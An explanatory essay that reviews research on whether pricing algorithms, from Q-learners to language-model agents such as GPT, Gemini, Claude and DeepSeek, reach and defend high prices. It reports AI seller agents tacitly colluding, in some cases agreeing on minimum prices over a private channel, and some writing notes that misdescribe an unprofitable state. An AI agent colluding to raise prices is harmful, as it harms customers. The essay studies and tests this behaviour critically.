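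Disturbances are common in markets, but most don't randomise every agent's choice, as those in the simulations do. A shortage, for example, may change only one seller's price. Buckley and colleagues expect partial disturbances to work less well, because each new equilibrium then resembles the last and gives the network less varied experience to learn from. An earlier workshop paper, also called *Natural Induction* (2022), goes further and warns that sustained profit maximisation makes a system forget what it has learned. The selfish agents of 2011 also maximised their payoffs all the time, so regular interruptions from shocks presumably kept them from forgetting. Pricing programs that pursue profit without such interruptions may be poor candidates for this kind of learning.

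The most serious mismatch is that the simulated ties are symmetric: each tie has the same strength for both agents. When an agent raises its own payoff by switching, it therefore raises the total payoff by twice as much. This makes the total a potential function, so the agents are sure to settle. Symmetry also leaves out the central conflict in a pricing market, where a seller gains by undercutting a high price but the sellers' joint profit falls. The simulated agents can get stuck at a poor equilibrium, but no agent can gain by switching away from the best one.

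Watson and colleagues reply that selfish changes make ties more symmetric over time, because s_i × s_j is the same for both agents. They also conjecture that better equilibria will on average have larger basins even when ties are asymmetric. The established brand and the imitator that chases it between advertising days are a difficult case for this reply. Their tie is negative for the brand and positive for the imitator. They match about half the time, so the changes to the tie largely cancel out and the chase may last a long time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites theoretical work in which chaotic behaviour becomes typical as the number of learning agents grows. Buckley and colleagues suspect that symmetry isn't essential, but they have not tested this.

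### A new ability or a new goal

Suppose some market met the conditions and its programs found better joint outcomes with experience. Those who see only equilibria could still explain every step by the programs' separate interests. Watson and colleagues agree, and say the system as a whole needs no motive. But they argue that selfish behaviour produces a higher total payoff with some ties than with others, so it still makes sense to say that the network has improved.

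This reply has some merit. In the network of 20 groups, more than a million possibilities remain if we know only that the agents will reach an equilibrium. Also knowing that the network has learned from its own behaviour narrows them to two, and the prediction that it will reach one of those two is right about 96 percent of the time. But getting better at reaching good outcomes may not amount to having a goal of reaching them.

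In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent goals in groups of AI agents. A group has an emergent capability when it can do something its members can't do alone, as a termite colony can build a mound although a single termite can't. It has an emergent goal when attributing that goal to the group helps predict its behaviour, even if attributing it to any member would be unhelpful. For example, a group of moderation bots might steadily shift the political views of a site's users, although each bot's only task is to increase engagement or filter out unwanted posts.

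They regard both possibilities as speculative for advanced AI. The closest demonstration they cite is a swarm of simple robots, modelled on termites, that built large structures without central coordination. As of 2025, they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced agents such as those based on large language models.

Natural induction clearly gives a network an emergent capability. The example of the four firms can help test whether it also gives the network the goal of a high total payoff. Suppose the firms continue for 100 rounds, so that the ties within pairs reach about 2 and those across pairs about 1.3. Business conditions then change the original part of each tie across pairs from 0.4 to −0.4. The divided market would now give each firm a payoff of 1.8, while a common format would give each only 0.2.

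The firms' past adjustments still affect the ties across the pairs, however, which drop only to about 0.5. So 14 of the 16 starting points still lead to a common format, and each round that ends there strengthens the ties that keep the firms there. A network that aimed at a high total payoff should switch to the better outcome, but this one keeps returning to the arrangement it has learned. If the change had come after 40 rounds, the ties across the pairs would have turned slightly negative, and most starting points would have led to the better outcome. An experimenter could run the same test on a market of real programs by changing which outcome has the highest payoff after different periods of learning.

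It also matters whose payoffs make up the total. In the simulations, the total includes the payoff of every agent in the network. If the agents are sellers and the network excludes their customers, a better joint solution means a higher joint profit, which the sellers may reach by charging customers more. Natural induction would then be a way for sellers to arrive at tacit collusion.

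## Are high prices defended or only left undisturbed? Pricing experiments

Sellers that have reached a high price, by natural induction or any other route, may still have a reason to lower it. When the two imaginary sellers both charge $3, either could raise its profit from $6 to $6.25 by cutting its price to $2.50. A threat could deter that cut. If every cut led to a round at $2, in which each seller earns $4, a seller that cut its price would gain 25 cents in one round and lose $2 in the next. Or the price may stay high only because neither seller has found out that a cut would raise its profit.

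Many economists use the word "collusion" only when a reward-punishment scheme defends the high price, meaning that sellers keep to it because undercutting would start a price war. Without such a scheme, the high price lasts only until a seller tries a more profitable one. Human managers rarely reveal whether such a scheme supports their prices, but an experimenter can stop two pricing programs from learning and check what each would charge after any pair of prices.

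### Fifteen prices and a memory of one round

Most of this research builds on one simulated market. Calvano and colleagues gave two Q-learning sellers a cost of $1 per unit (the currency is arbitrary) and 15 evenly spaced prices from $1.43 to $1.97. Each customer buys from one of the sellers or buys nothing. If a seller charges p and its rival charges r, the seller's share of the customers is

share = e^(4 × (2 − p)) / [e^(4 × (2 − p)) + e^(4 × (2 − r)) + 1]

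The 1 at the end represents the option of buying nothing. A seller's profit is its share multiplied by (p − 1). At the Nash price of about $1.47, each seller earns 0.223 per round. At the joint monopoly price of about $1.93, each earns 0.338, or 51 percent more.

The programs remember only the two prices from the previous round, so each table has 225 rows and 15 columns. Both programs begin by pricing at random and do so less often as time passes. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, the chance of a random price falls to 67 percent after 100,000 rounds and 2 percent after a million. The researchers stopped a session once neither program's preferred price for any pair of previous prices had changed for 100,000 rounds, and nearly every session reached that point.

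The sellers' profits ended between 0.70 and 0.90 on a scale where 0 is the Nash profit and 1 is the monopoly profit, depending on how fast the sellers learned and how much they explored. The average was 0.85 in the main setting, where about two thirds of the sessions settled on constant prices and the rest on short cycles. A third seller reduced the average to 0.64, and a fourth to 0.56. Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, rewrote the original program in another programming language and obtained the same range of profits for two sellers.

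Calvano and colleagues also removed the conditions that make a threat of punishment work. Sellers without a memory cannot respond to a price cut, and their profits ended only slightly above the Nash level. Sellers that care little about the future have little reason to fear a price war. Lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35 reduced the score to 0.16, and the gaps between the 15 available prices could account for most of that 0.16. High prices therefore seemed to depend on the sellers' ability to punish each other.

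### One forced price cut

The impulse-response test is a direct check for the punishment. Suppose two sellers have settled at $1.78. If one could count on the other to stay there, its best price for a single round would be about $1.60, which would raise its profit by about 10 percent. Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to make such a cut for one round, then let both follow their tables with no further learning.

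In the next round the rival lowered its price, and the seller that had cut first kept its own price low. Both prices then rose back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 percent of cases, the first seller lost more in the price war than it had gained from the cut. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish a price cut and then return to higher prices.

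They considered whether the pair was just settling back into place, like a marble in a bowl. They argued against this because both sellers went lower still after a small forced cut before they recovered, whereas a marble wouldn't roll further from the bottom before turning back. But pricing tables don't have to return that smoothly. Each of the 225 rows can contain any of the 15 prices, so the price that follows an unfamiliar state may be far from the last one. When the settled price was $1.78, the rival's next price was about $1.54 almost regardless of the size of the forced cut.

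Calvano and colleagues also found that sellers tended to earn more in settings where the rival responded with a larger percentage cut (correlation 0.76). Some of this may be arithmetic, because a drop to $1.54 is a larger percentage cut from $1.85 than from $1.70. Researchers still commonly interpret these cuts as punishment. Conjeaud and colleagues mapped how pairs of sellers with four possible prices move from one state to the next. They saw reward and punishment in most of their maps, though the pattern was missing in one version of their market.

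### Sellers who take turns

Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, found similar behaviour among sellers that set their prices in turn. His market has no costs, all customers buy from the cheaper seller, and sellers choose from seven prices, from 0 to 1 in steps of a sixth. The joint monopoly price is 1/2, at which each seller earns 0.125 per round. A seller that cut its price to 1/3 would earn 0.222 per round until its rival responded. Each program receives only the rival's current price, so it needs less memory than the programs in the market of Calvano and colleagues.

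In 667 of 1,000 runs, the sellers settled at a price above the competitive level, and neither could profit by changing its price, given the other's strategy. In 241 of those runs the sellers settled at the monopoly price of 1/2, and in each of these Klein forced one seller to cut its price. The rival undercut in reply, prices fell for a few rounds, and the first seller lost money overall. In each run, the price then jumped back to 1/2 in a single step. The jumps came at different times, so the average price across the 241 runs recovered gradually.

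The result also depends on how many prices the sellers can choose from. With 25 instead of seven, almost no runs ended in a Nash equilibrium. Prices fell in small steps until one seller jumped back up, and then the fall began again. The same seller always made the costly jump while the other waited and earned more. Average prices stayed above the competitive level, but usually at least one seller could have earned more by changing its strategy.

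### The same pattern without a threat

If the programs are defending a high price, they should not start a price war when a rival raises its price. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises led to price wars, as price cuts did. Some of their programs settled on outcomes worse than the Nash equilibrium and punished departures from those outcomes. A strategy that punishes every departure from a settled price can be part of an equilibrium, but human cartels are not known to punish members for charging too much.

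Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) questioned the test itself in *Artificial Collusion*. They reduced the market to two prices, a low one at the Nash level and a high one at the monopoly level. With four possible states there are only 16 strategies, so they could examine every pair. Each seller earns 0.338 if both charge the high price and 0.223 if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 0.368 and the other earns 0.118.

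One of the 16 strategies, win-stay lose-shift, charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price in the previous round and the low price otherwise. When both sellers use it and one is made to undercut, both charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high one. The undercutter earns 0.368 and then 0.223, less in total than the 0.338 per round it would have earned by not undercutting. No other deviation is profitable either, so this is an equilibrium in which undercutting is punished. In the market studied in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), the most successful Q-learners used this strategy.

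Suppose that both sellers charge the low price only in the round after seller 1 has undercut seller 2. If an experimenter forces seller 1 to undercut, the prices are exactly the same as under win-stay lose-shift, and seller 1 again ends up worse off. But seller 1 never responds when seller 2 undercuts, so seller 2 could charge the low price forever and earn 9 percent more. An experimenter could discover this by testing both sellers. With 15 prices, though, a seller can leave the settled price in a huge number of ways, and showing that one is unprofitable is little evidence that the others are.

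Den Boer and colleagues also ran Q-learners in the two-price market. Only about 43 percent of the runs settled on an equilibrium that contains a punishment, and 53 percent settled on no equilibrium at all. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75 percent of the time, so many high prices were not supported by an equilibrium with a punishment.

### Meeting a new rival

The programs also learn too slowly to serve their owners well. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that, with a discount factor of 0.95, profits earned after the first 165 rounds add less than 0.1 percent to the total that each program is supposed to maximise. During those first 165 rounds, the programs price almost entirely at random. The 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that both firms must use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, and suggests that they would need an explicit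 agreement to arrange this.

A firm could avoid the wait by training its program in a simulation first, but this would help only if what the program had learned still applied against a different rival. Calvano and colleagues tested this by pairing sellers from different sessions, with learning on but exploration off. The profit score fell from 0.85 to about 0.20 and then rose again. The new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original time, at somewhat lower profits. Calvano and colleagues took this as a sign that the earlier training still helped somewhat, but the new pairs may also have settled sooner because neither seller was still making random moves.

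Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, did the same with frozen policies and 20 prices. The high prices fell to near the Nash equilibrium. They attribute this to overfitting, since each program had learned the habits of one particular rival. They then trained programs that could see only their own last price, and high prices survived a change of partner in some versions of the market. A frozen program that cannot see its rival's price cannot retaliate against a cut, so these prices did not depend on a threat of retaliation.

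### An audit of 1,024 pairs

In November 2026, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso combined these challenges in one study. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers for two million rounds each in the market of Calvano and colleagues, froze all the policies and ran every test on the same pairs. The average collusion index, which measures prices rather than profits, was 0.67. This fits the earlier results, because a price two thirds of the way from Nash to monopoly gives the sellers about 87 percent of the extra profit.

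The original finding held up. When one seller had to undercut its rival for a round, the rival lowered its price in 99 percent of the pairs, and prices returned in 98 percent, after an average of 4.7 rounds. The undercut was unprofitable in 92 percent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. The rival cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, to about $1.51 on average, and prices returned as they had after an undercut.

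They looked for the reason in the structure of the tables. When two policies are frozen, the last pair of prices determines the next. There are only 225 possible pairs, so within 225 rounds some pair must come up again, and from then on the prices repeat. Whatever their tables contain, the sellers must therefore end in a constant pair of prices or a cycle, either of which is called an attractor. In 914 of the trained pairs, or 89 percent, all 225 states led to a single attractor, so these pairs return to it after any disturbance.

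To find out how much of this came from learning, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random numbers and repeated the test:

| | Trained pairs | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Prices return after a forced change | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average rounds before they return | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Average number of attractors | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| States leading to the largest attractor | 99.3% | 77.5% |
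| Returns that end at an index above 0.3 | 94% | 68% |

Random tables bring prices back most of the time, so a return is poor evidence of a learned punishment, although trained pairs return more reliably, sooner and to higher prices. A single attractor doesn't rule out punishment either. Two sellers that play win-stay lose-shift in the two-price market return to the high price from every state, and they do punish price cuts.

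Another test used scripted opponents. One of these charges a high price until the other seller undercuts it, then charges the Nash price forever. Against this opponent, 77 percent of the trained sellers undercut within four rounds and triggered permanent Nash pricing. The trained sellers' average index against nine scripted opponents was 0.155. These results count against the idea that the programs had learned how threats work in general. They are weaker evidence about how a seller treats the partner it trained with, because a new opponent soon leads it into states it has hardly experienced.

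The tables were large enough to encode a strategy that punishes undercutting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two such strategies by hand in tables of the same size, and both worked. In one, the seller charged the Nash price only for as long as its rival undercut. In the other, once the rival had undercut, the seller charged the Nash price permanently.

Re-pairing frozen sellers from different training runs reduced the average index from 0.669 to 0.134. Differences in the settled price don't explain the drop, because the index was about as low, at 0.138, when the sellers came from pairs that had settled at the same price. Two such sellers might well keep charging that price if they started there, but the average covers all 225 starting states, and from most of the others they evidently failed to reach it. Each seller's responses led back to the high price only in combination with those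 of its original partner.

### The best way to cheat

These tests are suggestive, but one could still argue that each pair of algorithms enforces its own high price with a crude punishment specific to that pair. The punishment might also be triggered accidentally by price rises, and it might not work on an algorithm from another pair. It would still count as a threat if it made leaving the high price unprofitable.

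Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore worked out the most profitable plan against each frozen partner. Because a frozen partner follows fixed rules, they could calculate the exact value of every choice in every state. The plan may involve undercutting several times, waiting, or steering the partner into a state where it charges a high price for no good reason. On average, the plan earned 17.5 percent more than the seller's learned policy. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already doing as well as possible, and only one pair consisted of two such sellers.

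This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who found that about half their sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium and that sellers lost only 0.2 percent on average by not playing their best reply. They concluded that even a smart opponent could do little to exploit the programs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two calculations measure different things. As they read it, the earlier one tests whether a seller could gain by changing a single price and then returning to its old policy. A price cut might fail that test because the old policy performs badly in the following rounds, yet still raise profits as the first step of a better plan. They infer this from the description of the original procedure, but if they are right, both results can be correct.

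Differences in training explain part of the gap. The 1,024 pairs trained for a fixed time, with prices reset at random every 10,000 rounds. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs without resets, until their policies met the original stability rule, the best plan gained 10.4 percent. The other results also held, though five pairs are too few for a precise estimate. The resets can't be the main reason for the single attractors, because Calvano and colleagues used none and found that 92 percent of their sessions returned to the same prices from every state.

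A seller can find such a plan without solving the whole problem exactly. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* froze one seller's policy and let its rival keep learning, and the rival learned to exploit it with a strategy more complex than a single undercut. The paper treats this as a way to detect collusion, arguing that a program that can learn punishments should also be able to learn to exploit them. But punishments that a rival can profitably exploit do not protect the high price.

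Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that high prices survive because no seller tries the price changes that would raise its profit. They suggest that this is a self-confirming equilibrium, possibly one that arises through spontaneous coupling. Their explanation fits the evidence for frozen sellers better than a full system of deterrence does.

One of their supporting arguments is weaker. They predicted that a finer set of prices would spread the same amount of exploration over more states and so weaken coordination. The average index did fall, from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200, and at the two finest levels almost every pair ended at the same price. But with 100 prices each table has a million cells, and the sellers had only two million rounds to fill them. A seller would also reach an index of about 0.24 by choosing the best reply to a rival that prices at random,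 a price den Boer and colleagues put at $1.58. Calvano and colleagues' tables start from the assumption that the rival prices at random. If the audited tables did too, these sellers may have learned almost nothing. Calvano and colleagues, who waited for their programs to settle, still found a profit score of 0.70 with 100 prices.

### Genuine and spurious collusion

The defenders agree that some high prices are mistakes. Calvano and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?*, call collusion genuine when sellers keep prices high because rivals would retaliate if they cut them, and spurious when sellers are missing a chance to earn more. They argue that which kind occurs depends largely on how the programs explore.

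In the example market, products are identical, each costs $1 and customers will pay up to $2. Sellers without memory cannot make threats, and those that explored at random almost always ended at about $1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Other sellers began with unrealistically high estimates for every price and tried new prices only as those estimates came down. They ended at much higher prices, even without memory, and the impulse-response test detected no punishment.

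Sellers that explored at random and remembered one round charged competitive prices when they gave little weight to future profits. When they gave future profits enough weight, they earned more than 80 percent of the monopoly profit, and this time the test did produce a price war. Calvano and colleagues reply to Epivent and Lambin that even textbook punishment strategies respond to price rises, but admit they find it puzzling that programs would learn to do this by trial and error.

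The dependence on memory and patience is good evidence that the sellers' responses to each other matter. The 2026 audit cannot rule out such an effect, because all its sellers had the same memory and the same discount factor of 0.95. While a program is exploring, it sometimes undercuts by chance. If a price war follows, the program lowers its estimate of the value of undercutting, but only if it gives weight to later profits. This would explain why patient sellers reach higher prices and why a single cut is rarely profitable. It would not protect the sellers against a better plan of several steps, because random exploration would almost never carry out such a plan from start to finish. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe the deterrence as incomplete for a similar reason.

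The defenders are also right that a frozen seller responds in the same way however often its rival exploits it. A seller that was still learning would change its prices as its profits fell, and the resulting competition could eliminate some or all of the 17.5 percent gain. The low prices after re-pairing may also be temporary, since Calvano and colleagues' sellers largely restored their profits when they kept learning. But recovery took tens of thousands of rounds. At one price change an hour, 20,000 rounds would take more than two years, though the wait might be short in fast financial markets.

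### Sellers with neural networks

All the sellers in the audit used tables and operated in one market with one kind of demand. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can respond to a price it has not encountered as it would to similar prices, so its responses away from the settled price may be less haphazard. If prices also vary continuously, the argument that some pair of prices must soon repeat no longer applies.

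The evidence on these learners is mixed. Calvano and colleagues cite earlier work by Frick as showing genuine collusion among learners that estimate both a policy and its value, but Den Boer and colleagues cite a study by Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov in which more sophisticated algorithms moved towards competitive prices. Deep learners can evidently reach high prices, but for the same reasons as with tabular learners, a price war after a forced cut would not establish that threats keep prices high.

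Most of the audit's other tests would carry over to neural networks. An experimenter can force a network's price up as well as down, or give it a new partner. Calculating the exact best plan would no longer be practical, but the experimenter could train a fresh program against the frozen one and see how much more it earns. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso leave open whether deep learners would pass.

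### What the sellers recover from

The trained pairs fit the thin account of goals very well. They show persistence by returning after almost every forced change, and most show plasticity by reaching the same prices from all 225 starting states. They also do clearly better than random tables. On this account, each pair's settled price, or cycle of prices, counts as its goal even if no threat protects it.

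The same pairs do not match their responses to the threat. If they were defending a high price, they should respond differently to a rival that raises its price than to one that undercuts, but they respond to both with a price war. They also don't respond much more strongly to a large cut than to a small one.

The scripted opponents also provide a lasting disturbance, which is closer to what regulation on Daisyworld has to withstand. When a rival permanently charged the Nash price, the trained sellers' own index averaged only 0.12, compared with 0.67 alongside their old partners. The market's average price fell about twice as far as it would have if they had not responded. Real punishment would also deepen the fall, because a price war lowers prices further, although the threat of one protects high prices by discouraging undercutting. But the trained sellers' index was also only 0.22 when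 their rival permanently charged the monopoly price and there was nothing to punish.

Training may explain why they recover so well from brief shocks. While two programs are exploring, random choices keep moving their prices up or down. A high-price pattern that could not recover from these moves would probably break up before learning ended, and Calvano and colleagues make a similar point about why their programs learn to restart cooperation. The surviving pairs can cope with the kind of disturbance they met during training, mostly a single odd price in either direction. They had hardly ever met a rival that undercut them according to a plan.

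## Do high-price regimes survive new rivals, and does anything select for them?

Arthur notes in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* that the nitrogen cycle has run in its modern form for about 2.7 billion years, although the species that carry out its steps have changed greatly. If a market regulates its price in a similar way, a high price should outlast the sellers that first reached it. But most of the Q-learners' high prices disappeared when frozen sellers were paired with partners from other training runs.

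Q-learners may not be the fairest test, because they can adapt to a new rival only by slow trial and error. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, can read a list of recent prices and respond to a new rival at once.

### Sellers that keep notes

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put OpenAI's GPT-4 in charge of both sellers in the market that Calvano and colleagues had built. They instructed each seller in plain English to maximise its long-run profit. Every round, the seller read recent results and the plan and insights it had written earlier, then set a price. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, although the sellers could not communicate and the instructions did not mention coordination. Seemingly harmless changes to the instructions' wording affected how high prices went. The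 sellers' plans often expressed worry about price wars, but a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice.

The neural network inside such a seller stays fixed during the experiment. Only the seller's notes and the table of results change, so an owner who replaced the seller with a fresh copy of the same model would lose only the notes.

Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, could not reproduce the original result because its models were no longer available. They instead gave a similar instruction to a newer model, GPT-5 mini, and let it choose among four prices. With no earlier history to read, it charged the competitive price unless the experiment started it in a high-price state, so its high price was an attractor with a small basin.

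### Four models in one market

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) studied sellers that run on different models. The market has the same kind of demand as before but four sellers, so the Nash price is $1.33 and the joint monopoly price is $2.05. Sellers have a strong incentive to undercut. If all four charge $2.05 and one cuts to $1.50, its profit per round rises from 0.20 to 0.34 and each rival's falls to 0.08.

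Lee used the cheapest current versions of Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek, with reasoning set as low as possible. The sellers saw the last 20 rounds and could leave themselves a plan and an insight, each up to 40 words. Lee tested 11 combinations, with 20 runs of 200 rounds for each. The profit score in the table is 0 at the Nash profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. A run counts as settled if prices moved in at most five of the last 50 rounds.

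| Sellers | Profit score | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | $2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | $1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | $1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | $2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | $2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | $1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | $1.56 | 16 of 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | $2.06 | 1 of 20 |
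| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | $1.55 | 3 of 20 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −0.11 | $1.55 | 2 of 20 |
| One of each | 0.02 | $1.41 | 5 of 20 |

The four GPT sellers scored below zero without competing. Their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying.

Lee concludes that the tendency to collude is a property of the model, but it probably also depends on the setting. GPT-5 nano, which ran Lee's GPT sellers, usually drifted above the monopoly price in Lee's four-seller market. Luo and colleagues found that it mostly went straight to the competitive price in a market with two sellers and prices capped at the monopoly level.

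Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Mixed markets had an average profit score of 0.31, compared with 0.40 for uniform ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Mixed markets that included Gemini tended to score higher than the average of their models' uniform markets, and those with Claude but no Gemini tended to score lower, but the results were noisy. After correction for the number of comparisons, only the market with one seller of each kind differed significantly, and only on one of two tests.

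The price a market settled at depended heavily on its opening price, which counts against the idea that prices were regulated toward a particular level. Every Gemini seller opened at $3.00 and every Claude seller at $2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and almost stopped moving. After that, Gemini changed its price in 8 percent of rounds and Claude in 3 percent.

In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices stayed at the opening $3.00. Each seller then earned about 0.03 per round, less than half the Nash profit. By Lee's demand formula, a seller that cut its price to $1.80 while the others stayed at $3.00 would have earned about 0.54, or 16 times as much. In their notes, the sellers nevertheless described a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave. This looks like a self-confirming equilibrium, and a market that regulated either its price or its profits for the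 sellers' benefit would have moved away from $3.00.

The sellers also did little to defend the prices they had reached. In the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude answered about half of all new undercuts with a price cut in the next round, but later they answered only about one in five. Lee did not force these undercuts, so this is not an impulse-response test, but a seller that responds so rarely gives its rivals little reason to fear a price cut.

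### Leaders and followers

In the markets that combined Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini charged $1.85 on average and DeepSeek $1.79. Because DeepSeek charged six cents less, it had a profit score of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini. DeepSeek scored only 0.24 in markets without other models. It did better alongside Gemini because Gemini's high opening price had kept prices high across the market.

Across the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. When the market had one seller running each model, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek, and Gemini was again third. Of the three models that could sustain high prices, Gemini raised prices the most and earned the least. Lee compares this to older theories of price leadership, in which one firm holds up the price and loses customers to firms that charge a little less.

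### When a newcomer arrives

Lee's sellers stayed for the whole run, so these results show what happens when different models are mixed, not when one replaces another. According to *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), other experiments with language-model sellers have had the same limitation. The mixed markets do suggest which newcomers could enter without ending high prices. DeepSeek sellers settled at much higher prices beside Gemini than they did alone. But only six of the 60 runs with two GPT sellers settled, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without any. GPT kept moving its prices slightly towards its rivals', and the rivals responded to each move, so prices kept changing.

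In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that other differences between sellers lower prices more. Two sellers running DeepSeek-R1, both told to care about long-run profit, charged 22 percent more than the competitive price. That premium fell to 10 percent when one of them cared only about the short run, and to 7 percent when one had less access to its rival's past prices. Replacing one seller with a Q-learner reduced it to 2 percent if the Q-learner was frozen and 8 percent if it kept learning. By contrast, pairing a large model with a smaller one left prices 21 percent above the competitive level, with the large model leading and the small one following.

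This seems to conflict with Lee's finding that mixing alone does not lower prices, but Lee's sellers all had the same instruction and information, while Keppo and colleagues varied both. A high price may therefore survive a newcomer built by a different company more easily than one with a different aim or poorer information about the market.

The number of sellers also matters. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, three patient sellers charged 36 percent above the competitive price, four charged 11 percent above it and five only 3 percent. A newcomer that joins without replacing an existing seller could therefore end the high-price regime even if it behaves just like the others.

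A high-price regime should survive a new seller most easily when the newcomer is a copy of the one that left. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three to eight agents with identical costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list. Anthropic counts this as collusion, although matching alone does not prove that prices were high, since identical competitors could also match at cost.

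Anthropic connects high-price regimes with how similarly agents act when they share a model and a situation. The same similarity can end cooperation. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, the agents all adopted one strategy and then all defected at the same time. Replacing one copy with another is only a weak test of whether a price can survive a new seller, because the new copy is likely to behave like the old one.

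Language models can also carry a regime to a new partner through memory. Outside pricing, Cahyono found that collusion between language-model agents can continue after the incentive that produced it is gone, and that the agents' memory sustains it.

Luo and colleagues ran the closest thing to a replacement test among sellers. They gave GPT-5 mini a record of earlier play against one opponent, deleted its old plans and insights, and paired it with a different opponent. Two of the six versions they compared earned close to the monopoly profit, both against themselves and against each other. One of the two had a record of play against tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. This version kept trying high prices even after a long spell of competition, and it gradually brought the high price back with some opponents but not others.

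This is a better result than the frozen Q-learners achieved, and the repeated attempts to restore a high price look more like active repair than anything in Lee's frozen markets. But there were only four possible prices and 50 rounds, and success depended on which partner the seller met. High prices can survive a change of partner, but there is little sign of a market that gets every newcomer to charge high prices.

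### Choosing which algorithm to use

In all these experiments, researchers chose which program each seller would run. Real firms choose their own, and they might keep collusive programs or drop them. Luo and colleagues study the choice itself as a game.

They first trained 500 pairs of Q-learners, which gave them 1,000 pricing policies. They then sorted the policies into three types by how well each did with its training partner and against an opponent playing the best reply to it. Collusive policies earned a lot with their partners but were easy to exploit. Robust policies did well in both cases, and less collusive policies earned little with their partners. A firm could choose any of the three types and combine it with fast, medium or slow further learning, or it could choose an untrained program, which made ten options in total.

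Each firm picks an option, and the experimenters randomly draw a policy of that type for it, excluding pairs that trained together. The two policies then compete for 10,000 rounds, about three months if prices change every 15 minutes as on Amazon. The experimenters repeat this many times to estimate the average profit for each pair of options, and use these averages to identify which pairs are Nash equilibria.

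When both firms had costs of $1, one equilibrium was for both to choose colluding policies that learn fast. These policies reached a profit score of about 0.7, even though they had not played each other before. In another equilibrium, the firms chose at random between colluding and robust policies and reached about 0.5. Two untrained programs scored about 0.65, but most trained programs could exploit an untrained one, so a firm would do better to choose something else.

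A threat is credible if the punishment would be worth carrying out, and Luo and colleagues found no credible threats in the pairs of algorithms they trained. A firm can thus have good reason to choose a collusive program even if no threat keeps the price high.

The result depends on the firms' costs. When both firms had costs of $0.80, the only equilibrium without random choice was for both to use slow learners of the less collusive type, though a collusive equilibrium with random choice also existed. When one firm's cost was $1 and the other's was $0.80, high prices no longer lasted. The firm with the lower cost did best with less collusive policies because it had more to gain from undercutting. Calvano and colleagues had found high profits even with unequal costs, but they gave both sellers the same algorithm and settings. This sensitivity to costs is an important limit on the result because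 rivals in real markets seldom have identical costs.

The results also depend on which algorithms are available. Bandit algorithms using the upper confidence bound colluded more strongly with one another than the Q-learners did, but an untrained Q-learner was a best reply to most of them. A collusive algorithm may therefore be a good choice when rivals use the same kind, but a poor one once a rival can choose something else.

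We also can't tell from an equilibrium how firms would reach it. Suppose owners copy the rival with the highest profit. In Lee's market of two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, both Gemini owners would switch to DeepSeek, and the average profit score would fall from 0.73 to 0.24. Copying would end the high price by spreading the program that gained most from it, much as Dawkins's mutant takes over. If the Gemini owners instead compared their own profits before and after the switch, they would see their score fall from 0.59 to 0.24 and might switch back. Whether competition between programs preserves a high price therefore depends on whether owners compare their profits with their rivals' or with their own earlier profits.

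### Petrol stations and Amazon

Lee's survey describes two field studies of pricing by real firms. Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations and found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had. Musolff (2022) documented repricing patterns on Amazon that are consistent with tacit collusion.

The petrol result rules out the explanation that the software merely helped each station to judge its customers better, because a single adopter should then have gained as well. The gain seems to come from how two programs interact, and Keppo and colleagues suggest that the programs may need to be alike.

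But several kinds of interaction would produce the same pattern. Each program might have learned to punish price cuts. Or both might test prices at the same times, so neither learns how much it would earn by cutting its price alone. Simple rules that immediately match every price cut would also remove the incentive to cut, without any learning. Data on margins and prices alone are not enough to distinguish these cases. Firms also choose when to adopt software, so some other change in the local market might have encouraged both adoption and higher margins.

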